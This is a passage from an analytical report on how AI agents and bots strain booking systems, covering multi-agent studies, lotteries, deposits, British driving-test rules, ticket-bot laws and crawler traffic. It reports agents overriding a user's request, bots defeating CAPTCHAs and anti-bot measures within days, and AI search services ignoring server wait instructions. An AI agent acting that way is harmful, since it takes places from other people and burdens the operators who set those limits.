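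In the other setting, groups of 4, 8 or 16 people arranged a shared food order, restaurant reservation or trip. One person in each group had a particular request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did. In 94% to 99% of the team runs that ended in an order or booking, someone had sent the request to the agent that made it, but that agent had received the message before committing in only 47% to 67%. Agents also overrode one another. In 65% to 77% of team runs, depending on the model, at least one agent made an edit that went against the request.

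Paliskara and colleagues reran failed runs with different safeguards. Without any new safeguard, 45.5% of the reruns succeeded for Claude Opus 5 and 30.3% for Claude Sonnet 5. Letting only a lead agent check out made almost no difference. When the platform blocked checkout until the agent had read its unread messages, the success rates rose to 73.1% and 62.3%. Adding notes on each item and requiring its owner's acknowledgement raised them to 78.9% and 72.0%.

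The platform check is the most useful of these results for a small service, because it is server-side enforcement and works whatever instructions a customer has given. But it solves a narrower problem than the studio's, because the people in these groups were trying to agree on one booking, while the studio's members are competing for too few places.

### Agents that make the same choice

Agents competing for places can also leave some unused. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, gave 16 agents one job each and a choice of two simulated services. In the main test, nine jobs remained with one round to go. Service A could complete six and service B two, so the group could finish eight. Every agent received the same record showing that A was working again after being out of action.

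Groups using GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 sent nearly every request to A, left B idle and completed about six jobs. Groups using the fifth model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, favoured B, the smaller service, and completed 4.88. If each agent had independently chosen A with a probability of 74%, the group would have completed 7.40 jobs on average.

The agents could not see one another's choices and had identical information, so nothing led them to choose differently. Giving each agent a different number, with no explanation, raised completions to 7.25 for both GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini. Giving the whole group the same number did not have this effect, and Claude Haiku 5.5 chose A every time, whatever number it was given. A booking service therefore can't rely on a method like this to spread out its customers' agents.

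At the studio, this would mean nine agents all requesting the six o'clock class, which has six places left, and none requesting the seven o'clock class, which has two. The damage is small if the agents have time to try again, so the problem is worst just before a deadline. When Ezaki and colleagues allowed another round, the loss disappeared in both models they tested.

Batch allocation can avoid the crowding if members rank the classes they would accept. Hagenbach and Kübler describe a version where the computer draws one applicant at random and gives her the slot she ranked highest, then draws another and gives her the remaining slot she ranked highest. If all nine members rank six o'clock first and seven o'clock second, the draw fills all eight places. Like the coordinator in *Worse Together*, the service has every request before it assigns any places. A few lines of ordinary code can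 do this without an AI model.

### What batch allocation costs a small business

The most obvious drawback is delay. Hagenbach and Kübler suggest collecting requests for residence-permit appointments in France over a week, so that applicants have time to log in. A gym member arranging childcare for Tuesday may not want to wait that long. A shorter period gives a quicker answer but shuts out people who check their phones less often, though a day would be plenty for most.

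Late cancellations are harder to handle, because when someone gives up a place on Monday night, there may be no draw left before the class. Offering the place to the first person who responds would bring back the race. The studio could instead keep the losing entries and draw from them whenever a place comes free, so that no one has to watch the page. It would still need to give the new winner time to decline, which may not be possible close to the start of the class.

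The draw also depends on each person entering only once. A gym can enforce this with its existing membership accounts and by checking people in at the desk. A restaurant that takes bookings from anyone with an email address would have to ask for a verified phone number, a payment card or identification, which costs money and puts off some customers. Hagenbach and Kübler also warn that collecting applications before deciding gives the operator information it could use to pick favourites.

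Customers who book on impulse may go elsewhere if they see a free table tonight but have to enter a draw for it. The business can avoid most of this loss by drawing lots only for times that regularly fill up. If three of the studio's 30 weekly classes are oversubscribed, the other 27 can stay first come, first served, and so can any places left after a draw. The owner also learns from a draw how many people wanted a class. Under first come, first served, a class with 20 places gets 20 bookings whether 21 people wanted it or 60.

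Waitlists are a simpler alternative, and Hakimov and colleagues point out that a scalper cannot exploit one by swapping names. But people join early in case they need a place later. In Stockholm, where the wait for a rental apartment has reached 20 years, parents put newborns on the list. An agent that joins every list for its user would make this problem worse.

### Deposits and who pays them

A deposit can replace some of the effort that once stopped members from reserving places they were unlikely to use. Let *p* now be a member's chance of attending, *v* the value of the place to her and *c* the bother of booking. If she loses a deposit *d* whenever she does not attend, she gains by booking only when

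*p* × *v* − (1 − *p*) × *d* > *c*.

For a $10 place, an agent that cuts the bother from $2 to $0.05 lowers the threshold from 20% to 0.5%. A $2.50 deposit raises it to 20.4%.

This works only if the studio keeps the deposit when she cancels. If it gives refunds until 12 hours before the class, the agent can cancel just before the deadline and she loses nothing. The studio therefore has to restrict free cancellation, and the cost falls on people whose plans change for good reasons. A member who attends nine of every ten classes she books loses an average of 25 cents per booking, while a nurse who may be just as keen, but whose shifts let her attend only half, loses $1.25.

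Deposits are a weaker defence against scalpers. Hakimov and colleagues give an example of a first come, first served market with 20 seekers, 15 slots, values spread between 10 and 100, and a deposit of 2. The scalper still enters, charges 28 and expects a profit of 259. Seekers who apply directly have a 21% chance of a slot, compared with 97% for those who pay the scalper. The deposit stops the scalper from holding slots without buyers, but most of the slots have buyers. A much larger deposit might work, but ordinary customers would find it harder to afford.

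In *Reversing Reserve Logic*, Odahara (2026) studies that difficulty using a model in which genuine users all value a slot equally but have different amounts of money to pledge, as young fans or small research teams might. An automated entrant values the slot less, but it can pledge more than most genuine users and open any number of accounts. The size of a pledge is therefore a poor guide to who values the slot most.

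Odahara looks for the best rule that uses only an account's pledge and the highest rival pledge. If the highest rival pledge is low, the top account gets the slot and its money back. If it is higher, the top account gets the slot but loses its money. If it is very high, the operator may keep the money and give the slot to nobody. An entrant competes against every genuine user, while a genuine user competes against one fewer genuine user, so a very strong runner-up suggests that the top account may be the entrant.

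The rule is designed to keep the entrant out. When it succeeds, every pledge the operator keeps comes from a genuine user, and an account can lose its pledge without winning. Odahara counts those payments as losses to the users and still finds the rule the best of its type. A neighbourhood studio would struggle to explain to a member why it had kept her money and left the place unfilled.

### Charging for popular times

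Prices remove the advantage of speed, because a fast agent still has to pay. In the earlier example of 10 slots and 50 applicants, the studio could charge the $40 itself. The same ten people would get places as when the scalper sold them, but the studio would receive the $400. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms in general to respond to cheap agent activity with charges or other limits on use.

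Charging for places shuts out people who cannot pay, and the ten winners pay for something that used to be free. Willingness to pay depends on income as well as desire, so a member priced out at $40 may want the class more than one who can easily afford it. Hakimov and colleagues looked for a system without prices because public offices are meant to serve everyone equally. A private studio has more freedom to charge, but members who already pay a monthly fee may resent a surcharge on the only classes they can attend. Under batch allocation, keen members with money or fast software lose their advantage, and some people who badly want the class lose out to others who hardly care.

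### What real customers might do

The Berlin participants received the result of each draw within moments, so the experiment could not measure how customers feel about waiting a day. They earned €14.73 on average for a session of about 100 minutes, and a seeker who failed to get a slot earned nothing in that round. They could not switch to another gym, cancel because a child was ill, or enter a draw for a class they barely wanted to attend. The experiment supports the claim that people learn not to pay a scalper who can't improve their chances, but it does not estimate how many bookings a studio would lose by making customers wait.

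The simulations by Paliskara and by Ezaki have a similar gap. They represent users only as written requests, so no user changes their mind, complains or overrides an agent. The researchers also chose how many agents took part and gave all the agents in each run the same model, while a studio's members would use a mixture of models and some would still book by hand. Agents running different models might crowd onto one class less than the simulated groups did, because they would make different choices.

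A studio could learn some of this with little effort by using a draw for two or three of its fullest classes for a month and leaving the others unchanged. It would learn the most from counting how many people enter, how many winners attend, and how many losers enter again.

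## Field records from tickets, driving tests and appointments

Driving-test centres, passport offices, consulates and concert promoters have dealt with automated booking for years. They mostly faced scripted bots, so their records contain little about AI agents. The records do show what happens when bookings are no longer limited by how fast people can act, and how long various remedies keep working. They also cover both professional resellers, who book slots only to resell them, and customers who use software to find a slot for themselves. Operators often treat the two groups alike.

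### Driving tests in Great Britain

The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), which runs driving tests in Great Britain, releases most slots at 6 a.m. on Mondays, up to 24 weeks ahead, and gives each one to whoever books it first. The average wait, by the DVSA's own measure, rose from just over five weeks in February 2020 to 22 weeks in September 2025, according to *Investigation into car driving test waiting times* (2025) by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog.

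DVSA estimates that the pandemic prevented 1.1 million driving tests, and by September 2025 it had only 83 more examiners than in February 2021. Bots did not start the shortage of tests, but the shortage made slots worth reselling. The standard fee is £62, and some people reported paying as much as £500.

*Improving car driving test booking rules*, the government's summary of a public call for evidence, covers 21,656 learners, new drivers and parents. Almost a third had used an unofficial service to get an earlier date, and they paid £122 on average. The government's wording would include people who used cancellation checkers, which look for free slots and alert the customer, as well as people who bought from resellers. The figure therefore doesn't show how many people used a reseller, although the National Audit Office at one point describes the whole group as resellers' customers. People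 who had struggled to get a test were also probably more likely to respond.

The booking system did not check that the person booking was the learner whose licence number they entered, and it let instructors swap slots between learners so that they could put forward whoever was most ready. This let resellers hold a slot under one learner's licence and swap it into a buyer's name. The scalper in Hakimov and colleagues' model makes money from the same kind of transfer. Swaps rose from 39,000 in 2019 to 327,000 in 2024, or 17% of all tests. Some were honest swaps by instructors, but some learners had more than 100 swaps in their name.

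Ordinary learners began to hoard test slots too. Some booked a test before their first lesson, expecting to be ready by the test date. Others took any free slot in the country and planned to move it later. Learners with tests booked at Inverness lived 133 kilometres away on average, compared with 13 kilometres at West Wickham in London, although some may have been students living near the test centre. Each speculative booking took a slot from someone local, which gave the next learner more reason to do the same.

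### Technical barriers

DVSA bought bot-protection software, supported by expert analysts from the supplier. The National Audit Office reports that this worked at first. Then traffic through the protection rose from around 10 million requests a day in September 2024 to around 50 million a year later. DVSA provided about 5,400 tests a day in 2024–25, so the later figure is roughly 9,000 requests for every test. Learners clicking by hand seem unlikely to account for most of that, even though one person using the site generates many requests. When DVSA introduced a key new anti-bot measure, bot developers neutralised it within a day.

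In 2022, more than 700,000 people in Israel were waiting for passport appointments. Several government offices used a booking platform called MyVisit, which opened new slots at seven in the morning. *Bots Are Scalping Israeli Government Services* (Avnon, 2022) describes how a few developers released a free program, GamkenBot, that booked a slot for anyone who entered their details and preferred location. Soon afterwards, a different group began selling appointments for more than $100 each. MyVisit added a CAPTCHA, a test to distinguish people from programs, but the sellers' bot was passing it within days.

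Avnon works for Akamai, which sells more elaborate bot defences, and so has a reason to call CAPTCHAs inadequate. But people clearly kept reselling appointments. The Times of Israel's *Population Authority to open new office* reports that networks had been capturing them for at least a year and that people were paying up to $250 for one.

Avnon also concedes that a sufficiently determined attacker can get past any bot protection, "at least at small scale". This matters more for a studio than for a passport office. A reseller of passport appointments has to make hundreds of bookings, which gives the operator a pattern to look for, but a studio member's agent may make only one a week.

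Hakimov and colleagues report that scalpers charged up to $500 for free visa appointments at the German consulates in Beirut, Tehran and Shanghai. The consulates tried changing their procedures. In Beirut, where many Syrian refugees were applying in 2014, new slots were booked almost at once, yet many of the people booked never turned up. This happens when a scalper books slots under false names and fails to sell them all.

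The German Foreign Office waited before returning cancelled slots to the system, added more slots, outsourced some of the work to private firms and gave out some appointments by email. In 2019 scalpers were still active, and the Beirut embassy was warning applicants on its website about agencies that charged several hundred euros or sent forged confirmations. The delay was presumably meant to stop scalpers from cancelling a slot and instantly rebooking it, but like releasing slots at random times, it probably hindered people more than software. The remaining online slots still went to the fastest applicant after all four changes.

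Apple had a similar experience with free repair appointments at its shops in China. It added identity checks, but Hakimov and colleagues point out that getting a slot still depended on speed.

DVSA plans to introduce a new booking system between 2026 and 2030, at a lifetime cost of £181 million, partly because it expects the system to deal with bots better. Small venues can't afford a system like that, so a studio would have to rely on its booking vendor, which can spread the cost over many customers. But a place in a $10 exercise class is worth much less to a reseller than a driving test slot, so a simple barrier might keep resellers away for longer than it did at DVSA. It would be less effective against members' own agents, because they don't need to make a profit.

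### Laws against ticket bots

The US Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016, or BOTS Act, forbids getting around the controls that enforce a ticket seller's purchase limits or its rules on the order of buying. It also forbids selling tickets obtained this way if whoever sells them took part or should have known. Despite the name, a buyer can break the Act without using a bot. The Act applies only to events at venues that hold more than 200 people, so it would not protect a studio with 20 places.

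The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) first used the Act in January 2021. Robertson reports in *FTC fines three ticket scalping companies for illegally using bots* that the three companies had bought more than 150,000 tickets and would pay $3.7 million in total. That is less than $25 a ticket, which a broker could probably recover from the mark-up on a popular concert.

More than four years passed before the next case. In March 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that encouraged the FTC to enforce the Act rigorously. In the following months, according to Relix's *StubHub to Pay $10 Million in FTC Settlement*, the agency announced its second action against ticket brokers. The National Consumers League, an advocacy group, identifies the target as Key Investment Group and its affiliates. The companies allegedly used bots and other illegal tactics to get around purchase limits, bought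 hundreds of thousands of tickets, and resold them on sites including Ticketmaster's resale platform. A company that earns fees on both the original sale and the resale may not be eager to enforce its limits.

In a later case, Elite Events and Tickets agreed to a proposed settlement with more than $10.7 million in penalties. MyChesCo's *FTC Targets Ticket Broker Over Bulk Buying Tactics* explains that the FTC would suspend most of this once the defendants paid $300,000, because they said they could not pay the rest. They would therefore pay less than 3% of the total unless they had misrepresented their finances.

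Enforcement has become more regular since then. National Law Review's *FTC Signals Enforcement Priorities for Consumer Protection in 2026* (2026) reports that the head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau named the Act as a priority on 5 March, and the agency's testimony to the Senate (FTC, 2026) also lists it. It is too early to judge the effect. The three rounds of cases came without a count of the tickets bots bought before and after, so we can't tell from them whether the law reduced the practice. The later allegations closely resemble those of 2021, so the first fines evidently did not deter every broker.

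British and European laws focus more narrowly on resale. British regulations from 2018 make it an offence to use software to buy more tickets than the seller allows for financial gain. Since 2022, EU consumer law has banned traders from reselling tickets to consumers if the traders used automated means to get around purchase limits or other buying rules. A fan whose agent bought two tickets over the limit for her family would probably break neither law, because she would not be reselling them. She could still break the American law, which does not require profit.

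Legal action against people who sell public appointments has had mixed results. Berlin's authorities tried to take legal action against a website, run by university students, that sold appointments at the city's public offices. Hakimov and colleagues report that this failed, and that the students paused sales only after the authorities had added slots and threatened them. In Israel, police arrested a man on suspicion of fraudulently booking hundreds of passport appointments and selling them, according to Israel National News. Several networks were selling appointments in Israel, so one arrest may not have ended the trade.

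DVSA mostly enforced its own terms and conditions. It suspended 4,500 business accounts in 2022 until their owners could show they were complying, and closed 880 between January and September 2025, leaving about 11,600. The National Audit Office found that DVSA could not say how many businesses were profiting from its system or what its enforcement had achieved.

### The booking rules of 2025 and 2026

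In 2025, DVSA began limiting how many times each test could be swapped, first to 30 times and then, from July, to 10. Swaps still accounted for 16% of tests between January and September, compared with 17% the year before. A limit of 10 stops the most extreme accounts, but a reseller needs only one swap to pass a slot to a buyer.

The government went much further in 2026. *Changes to driving test booking rules in 2026*, its official guidance, lists the new rules:

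| Subject | Old rule | New rule | In force from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to a booking, including swaps | Up to 6 | 2 | 31 March |
| Who may book and manage a test | The learner or an instructor | The learner only | 12 May |
| Unofficial services that search for slots | Allowed | Banned | 12 May |
| Where a learner may move a test | Any centre | The three nearest centres, or the one first booked | 9 June |

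The package makes it illegal to book a test for someone else. It also limits changes and locations, which the booking server can enforce. These limits make it harder to hoard a slot in Inverness for a learner in London. Learners can still legally swap tests, but each swap counts towards the limit on changes.

At first DVSA relied heavily on learners' honesty. DVSA's *Changes to the driving test booking rules* (2026), published the day before the learner-only rule began, states that the agency was adding no further identity checks at that stage. Learners had to confirm that they were the person taking the test. By late August DVSA had introduced identity checks for swaps and a process for suspending accounts' online access if they misused the service. A suspended learner can still book by phone.

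The rules did not change how DVSA allocates slots. It still releases them on Monday mornings to whoever books first, and an earlier slot freed by a cancellation still goes to whoever notices it first. In terms of Hakimov and colleagues' model, DVSA made it harder to transfer a slot between names but did not remove the advantage of speed. A learner can still gain by using fast software to book in her own name, which may be why DVSA needed a separate ban on search services.

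### What happened to waiting times

DVSA publishes two measures of waiting time, and they moved in opposite directions. The older one is the number of weeks until the first week with at least 10% of its appointments still free. This is roughly what a learner sees on opening the booking page. It can't go above 24 weeks, because the system takes bookings only that far ahead. The National Audit Office pointed out that if DVSA shortened the booking window to 18 weeks, the reported average would fall from 22 weeks to 18 without anyone getting a test sooner. The newer measure is the median time between booking a test and taking it, among everyone tested that month.

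The May figures below come from DVSA's *Giving you a clearer picture of driving test waiting times* (2026), the March and July figures from DVSA's *Listening, learning, changing* (2026), and the October median from DVSA's *Driving test appointments*.

| 2026 | March | May | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median wait, in weeks | 9.0 | 9.7 | 11.1 | 10.3 |
| Weeks until 10% of appointments are free | 22.1 | 21.8 | 20.7 | – |
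| Share of appointments still free | 7.7% | 9.3% | 11.8% | – |

More appointments were free by July, but the median wait for people tested that month was two weeks longer than in March. DVSA had expected this, because it was closing down unofficial ways of finding earlier tests. Andrew Hebditch, commenting on the agency's June post, had predicted the same thing. He argued that many learners had used apps to move their tests forward, so the median would rise once DVSA made that harder.

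The July median is too early to show the full effect of the new rules. Half of the people tested in July had waited more than 11.1 weeks, so they had booked by mid-May, before most of the changes could affect their original booking. The October median is a better guide because at least half of the people tested then had booked after the last rule took effect. It was lower than July's but still 1.3 weeks above March's.

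DVSA was also providing many more tests, which could explain the improvement in availability. It had 10.9% more examiners in July 2026 than a year earlier and carried out 197,295 tests that month, 26,452 (about 15%) more than in July 2025. In September 2025 the booking window held roughly 650,000 appointments. If it was still about that size in 2026, the rise in the share of free appointments from 7.7% to 11.8% amounted to about 27,000 tests, close to the number added in July 2026 alone. DVSA says the booking rules contributed to the improvement but were not the only cause.

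The supply of driving tests continued to grow. In October, *Driving test wait times finally dip below 20 weeks* (Jervis) reported about 2.16 million tests over the past year. The headline appears to use the older measure of waiting time, since the median wait was already far below 20 weeks.

The rules were meant to make access fairer, but neither measure directly shows whether they did. The median wait could rise because former app users wait longer, even if learners who never used an app now wait less. To find out, DVSA would have to compare the two groups before and after the change. It would struggle to do this from its booking records, because the National Audit Office found that DVSA could not tell bots' bookings from people's.

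Paid services have adapted to the rules. Total Drive quoted the head of the Driving Instructors Association as saying that the complicated official process for swaps had "given birth to a new crop of test booking services". In late November 2026, Driving Test Cancellations 4 All's *Updates to the driving test for learner drivers* still advertised a paid service that looks for another learner with a compatible booking. The two learners then complete the swap with DVSA themselves. This is much less harmful than hoarding, since both people already have a test, but it shows that learners will still pay for help getting a better date.

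### More slots, queues in person and lotteries

Israel eventually added capacity and temporarily changed how it allocated appointments. The new passport office was meant to provide hundreds more appointments a day. The Times of Israel's *Battling backlog, Interior Ministry to open up passport services without appointments* describes a second plan, to let people renew passports at four branches without an appointment between 14 May and 15 June, from 7:30 a.m. to 10 p.m.

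A walk-in service limits requests to human speed again, because a bot can't stand in line and a seller has no appointment to sell. It also brings back waiting, which is harder for some people than for others. The plan was a temporary measure to reduce a backlog, and we can't tell from the announcement how much it helped. A gym could similarly keep five of a class's 20 places for people who turn up at the door, though members who travel a long way would risk being turned away.

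Adding capacity helps regardless of what software customers use, but it can be expensive. Each driving test costs DVSA about £86 to provide, but the standard fee is only £62. Berlin and the German consulates also added slots, but scalping continued in Beirut because demand still exceeded supply. A studio needs a free room and an instructor to run a second class on Tuesday.

Lotteries are common where popular events sell tickets below the price people would pay. Hakimov and colleagues list the football World Cup final, the Wimbledon tennis tournament and some baseball teams' games, where lottery winners can buy a small number of tickets. Some Chinese cities use lotteries to distribute a limited number of car licence plates, while others auction them or combine the two methods. These examples show that large operators can run a draw and that customers will take part. None includes measurements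 from the same event before and after a lottery replaced a race, so the Berlin laboratory experiment remains better evidence on whether a draw keeps scalpers out.

Northwestern University used another method to remove the race for tickets to sports events. Its "purple pricing" started with a high price and lowered it over time, and anyone who had paid more than the final price got the difference back. Fans therefore had little reason to rush or to wait for a lower price. For a gym, though, the method has the same drawbacks as any other charge for popular times.

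### Customers who use software for themselves

GamkenBot is the clearest case of software that ordinary people used to get their own appointments. It was free, and Avnon reports that the public welcomed it. It could not create appointments, so each one it found for a user was one somebody else did not get. If everyone had used it, they would have been no better off on average, like the studio's members once all 50 have agents. It helped people who had heard of it, who were probably not those who most needed a passport.

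British cancellation checkers did much the same job for a fee. Some only alerted the learner to a free slot, while others tried to change the booking once she had agreed. They could also have benefited the service as a whole. Learners cancelled 84,901 tests through the booking system in 2024–25, and DVSA can't tell how many of those slots other people took. The National Audit Office notes that a slot is less likely to be filled when the cancellation comes close to the test date. Software that spots the free slot within minutes gives somebody a better chance of using it. At the studio, members' agents could also fill places left empty by late cancellations.

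The British ban applies even when a learner uses these tools only to find her own test. The rise in the median wait after DVSA closed them down is the best evidence from 2026 on what customers gained by using software for themselves, although it concerns specialised apps and not AI agents. Irish politicians have raised similar complaints, and *Minister warns booking driving tests through third-party apps is creating a backlog* (Clarke, 2026) also reports a parliamentarian's concern that apps charge "extortionate" fees for a service that the Irish road safety authority provides free. The fee matters much less when a learner already has a general-purpose agent that can check for tests.

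The British guidance mentions websites and apps but not AI agents, though its ban would probably cover an agent that repeatedly scans for cancellations. A friend or relative may still help with a booking, but only if the learner is with them. An agent that works while its user is asleep would not meet that condition.

DVSA can enforce such a ban because learners cannot take an official driving test anywhere else. A studio that cancelled members' bookings for using an agent might lose them to another gym. DVSA also limits how often anyone can search, which slows down both agents and anxious learners. Yet a learner who wants an earlier test still has to keep looking, because most centres have no waiting list and DVSA does not send alerts when a slot opens. In June the agency advised instructors to encourage pupils to check regularly. When another commenter proposed giving each test centre a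 waiting list, DVSA replied that this would be a significant change and need careful thought about fairness and practicality. A waiting list would remove much of the reason to use a search tool, because learners would no longer have to watch for cancellations.

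## Who pays for repair, traffic and mistakes

A studio pays a monthly subscription for booking software it cannot change, whereas DVSA can order a new system. When agents get around the software's rules, somebody has to fix it, pay for the extra traffic, and compensate any customer who lost a place. If the studio turns agents away, it may lose sales. The party that pays first is often not the one that could have prevented the cost most cheaply, so it matters whether prices, contracts or the law pass the cost on.

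### Repairing the software

Suppose a vendor's programmer needs ten hours, at $100 an hour, to add a missing check on cancellations and test it. If the vendor runs the software for 500 studios, the repair costs $2 per studio and protects them all at once. If each studio has installed its own copy and pays a technician $150 to update it, the studios spend another $75,000. The owner of a home-made site who needs the same repair pays the full $1,000.

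| Where the software comes from | Who can repair it | Who pays first | How the cost can be passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vendor runs it for many venues | Only the vendor | The vendor | Slightly higher subscriptions |
| The venue installs its own copy | The developers write the repair and the venue installs it | Both | The venue's prices |
| The owner made it with an AI tool | The owner, with the same tool or a hired programmer | The owner | The owner's prices |

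The shared vendor can make the repair most cheaply, but it may have little reason to. Suppose that in the earlier hypothetical gym, where members' agents come across the flaw twice a year, each discovery costs one member a $10 place. That gym's members lose $20 a year, too little to justify a $1,000 repair. The members of 500 such gyms lose $10,000 a year, so a single repair by the vendor would pay for itself in about five weeks. But the vendor doesn't bear that loss. It suffers only if enough gyms complain or leave, and few would over two cancellations a year that look like glitches.

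Gupta advises small businesses to ask their booking provider what checks separate one customer's account from another's. Asking takes one email, but in the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), only 12% of micro businesses (fewer than ten employees) and 22% of small businesses (ten to 49) said they reviewed the security risks posed by their immediate suppliers.

An owner who does ask may be unable to judge the answer. The UK government's *Cyber security skills in the UK labour market 2025*, based on interviews in 2024, found that 49% of businesses lacked basic skills such as setting up a firewall. Some 30% lacked advanced skills such as penetration testing, which means attacking a system with permission to find its flaws. About 31% paid outsiders to handle some of their security, and 23% of those businesses were not confident they could tell whether they were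 getting value for money.

Paying for outside help doesn't solve the studio's problem. In the breaches survey, 44% of micro businesses had an external security provider, up from 39% a year earlier. A provider can protect the studio's laptops and email, but it can't add a check to the booking vendor's server. A specialist would be more useful at the vendor. The median salary in British advertisements for core security jobs was £55,000 in 2024. One studio couldn't afford that, but split among 500 studios it comes to £110 a year each.

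Small firms also have an understandable reason to spend little. In the breaches survey, the median cost businesses reported for their most disruptive breach or attack was £0, the 75th percentile was £200, and the worst 5% cost £4,000 or more. Most of these incidents involved phishing, the use of deceptive messages to obtain passwords or money. The survey counts only incidents that a business noticed, so a gym that thought a wrongly cancelled place was a glitch would not have reported it. The figures help explain why owners don't worry about booking flaws, but they are weak evidence of how much those flaws cost.

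### Repairs by AI

AI may be making repairs cheaper. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 46 real flaws from six open-source applications, including a medical records system and a cloud storage platform. Each model received a description of the flaw, an explanation of how to exploit it, and source code. A repair counted only if it stopped the exploit and still let users do what they were entitled to do. The researchers ran each model three times on each flaw.

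Two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, repaired 79.0% and 76.8% of the flaws. Eight models that had to answer in a single response, and saw only the files changed by the official repair, averaged 37.7%. Much of this gap was unrelated to security. More than a third of the single-response repairs failed because mistakes such as a wrong line count prevented the software from applying the change. Letting the models see the error message and try again raised the average to 51.2%, and letting them look through the rest of the code raised it to 66.0%. With this help, Claude Opus 4.8 improved from 30.4% to 75.4%, almost matching Claude Code, which used the same model.

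The vendor could use such a tool straight away because it has the code and a programmer to check the result. The studio can't, because it has no access to the code. The owner of a home-made site has the code and probably the tool, but has no description of the flaw, which every model in the benchmark received, so somebody has to find the problem first.

That owner would also have trouble telling whether a repair had worked. Across all the test conditions, 810 repairs applied cleanly but failed a test. Of these, 588 (73%) left the flaw open while the application's ordinary functions worked normally, so an owner who clicked around the site afterward would see nothing wrong. Another 169 closed the flaw but broke something for legitimate users, and 53 failed in both ways. The owner might notice these failures.

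The models' most frequent error was misunderstanding who should be allowed to do what. This affected 23% of the repairs that could be applied, while 6% had the check in the wrong place. The owner of a small site can easily write down a rule such as "Members may cancel only their own bookings, but the receptionist may cancel anyone's", which the tool would otherwise have to guess.

Professional developers make these mistakes too. Five of the 46 official repairs failed at least one of the researchers' tests. One was for OpenEMR, an open-source medical records system whose online portal let a patient access another patient's appointment. The August 2022 repair stopped this, but it could also lock patients out of their own appointments. The developers corrected the repair nearly two years later. A clinic that had installed the first version promptly would have had the further work of answering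 phone calls from patients.

The cost of finding software flaws has fallen faster than the cost of repairing them. Liu, He and colleagues cite Anthropic's May 2026 report on Project Glasswing, which used an AI model to find more than 10,000 serious flaws in widely used software within a month. Of the 530 that Anthropic had disclosed to the software's maintainers, 75 had been repaired. The maintainers had had little time to respond, so that share probably rose later. Still, a small booking vendor that suddenly receives forty reports from customers' agents has to pay someone to read them, even if AI writes every repair.

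### Carrying automated traffic

The server's operator is the first to pay for traffic. For most venues the operator is the vendor, which can recover the money through subscriptions. The best accounts of what automated traffic costs come from organisations that publish large collections online, and most of these accounts concern crawlers that gather data for AI companies.

Engineers at the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, reported that the bandwidth used for downloading images, video and other media had grown by 50% since January 2024, mostly because of automated programs (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025, *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*). Bots made about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the most expensive traffic. People tend to read the same popular pages, which Wikimedia can serve cheaply from copies in regional data centres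 close to readers. Because crawlers read everything, they more often request pages that have to come from a central data centre. On these figures, a bot's page view generates roughly three and a half times as much expensive traffic as a person's.

The extra load also leaves less capacity for surges in traffic. When Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, many people watched a 90-minute video of a 1980 debate, and some of Wikimedia's internet connections filled up for about an hour, slowing page loads. The engineers said their systems would normally have handled such a surge. They did not estimate the cost, but they described constant work for the staff who have to block crawlers before readers notice a slowdown.

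A commenter on the article, a long-standing Wikipedia contributor, argued that Wikimedia was partly to blame. It had long offered bulk downloads of its text, which put much less strain on its servers than millions of separate requests, but had offered no public equivalent for its media files for over a decade. Mueller replied that crawlers also took material available in bulk, probably because their operators prefer one tool that works on every site. Both points seem fair, as bulk media downloads would have helped, but only with companies willing to use them.

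Smaller institutions have had similar trouble. Shearer and Walk's *The impact of AI bots and crawlers on open repositories* (2025) surveyed online research archives. Over 90% of the 66 that responded had problems with aggressive bots, often several times a week, leading to slow service or outages, according to the Open Scholarship Policy Observatory. GLAM-E Lab's *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline* covers galleries, libraries, archives and museums. Of the 43 organisations surveyed, 39 had seen traffic increase and 27 attributed the increase to AI bots, according to daily.dev's *Bots are overwhelming websites with their hunger for AI data*. Institutions with a problem had more reason to answer, so neither survey gives a reliable rate for all archives or museums. Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia* (2025) reports that many open-source software projects, including the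 development platform SourceHut, are struggling with the same crawlers.

Owners can miss growing bot traffic until their site fails. Museums Association's *AI scraper bots are disrupting online collections, report finds* (2025) notes that many respondents noticed the growth only when it knocked their collections offline. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Are AI Bots Knocking Digital Collections Offline* (2025) explains that the growth goes unnoticed because popular tools for counting visitors deliberately leave out bots, and a first wave that raises a server's load from 15% to 35% makes no visible difference. The effect becomes visible when a later wave takes the load to 90%. The server recovers once the bots leave, so the lasting burden is mostly staff time.

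PatronView, a database of charitable donations that its owner built largely with AI tools, is the closest of these to a small business. In *99% of My Website Traffic Is Bots* (PatronView, 2026), the owner counts 214 page loads by bots for every one by a person, and 3.6 million requests from one group of bots in a single day, or about 42 a second. He has spent a year trying to keep bots out.

### What this means for a booking site

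PatronView has 1.5 million pages, and Wikimedia's media library has 144 million files. A studio with 30 classes a week has a timetable, a price list and a few photographs, which a crawler can copy in seconds, with little need to copy them often. What crawlers cost archives and museums is therefore a poor guide to what they will cost a studio, though a vendor that hosts thousands of venues on the same servers is more exposed to these costs.

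Requests that an AI assistant makes for a particular user are more relevant. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) asked several AI search services questions about test pages and logged every request that reached the servers hosting those pages. OpenAI's and Anthropic's services made a median of one request per question, and xAI's made six. If 300 members each asked about the timetable ten times a day, the site would receive between 3,000 and 18,000 requests a day, or at most about one every five seconds on average, which ordinary web hosting can easily handle.

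These services handled server problems less well. After a server error, OpenAI's sent three to eight requests, while Anthropic's stopped after one. When the server's response specified a ten-second wait, none of the three waited and then tried again. They did reduce the server's load by using a stored copy of the page to answer later questions, including those from other customers. OpenAI kept its copies for about half an hour, but Anthropic and xAI could give outdated answers for a day or more. Reusing old copies of a class timetable would shift a burden from the vendor to the member, who might be told that Tuesday's class has places when it filled up the day before.

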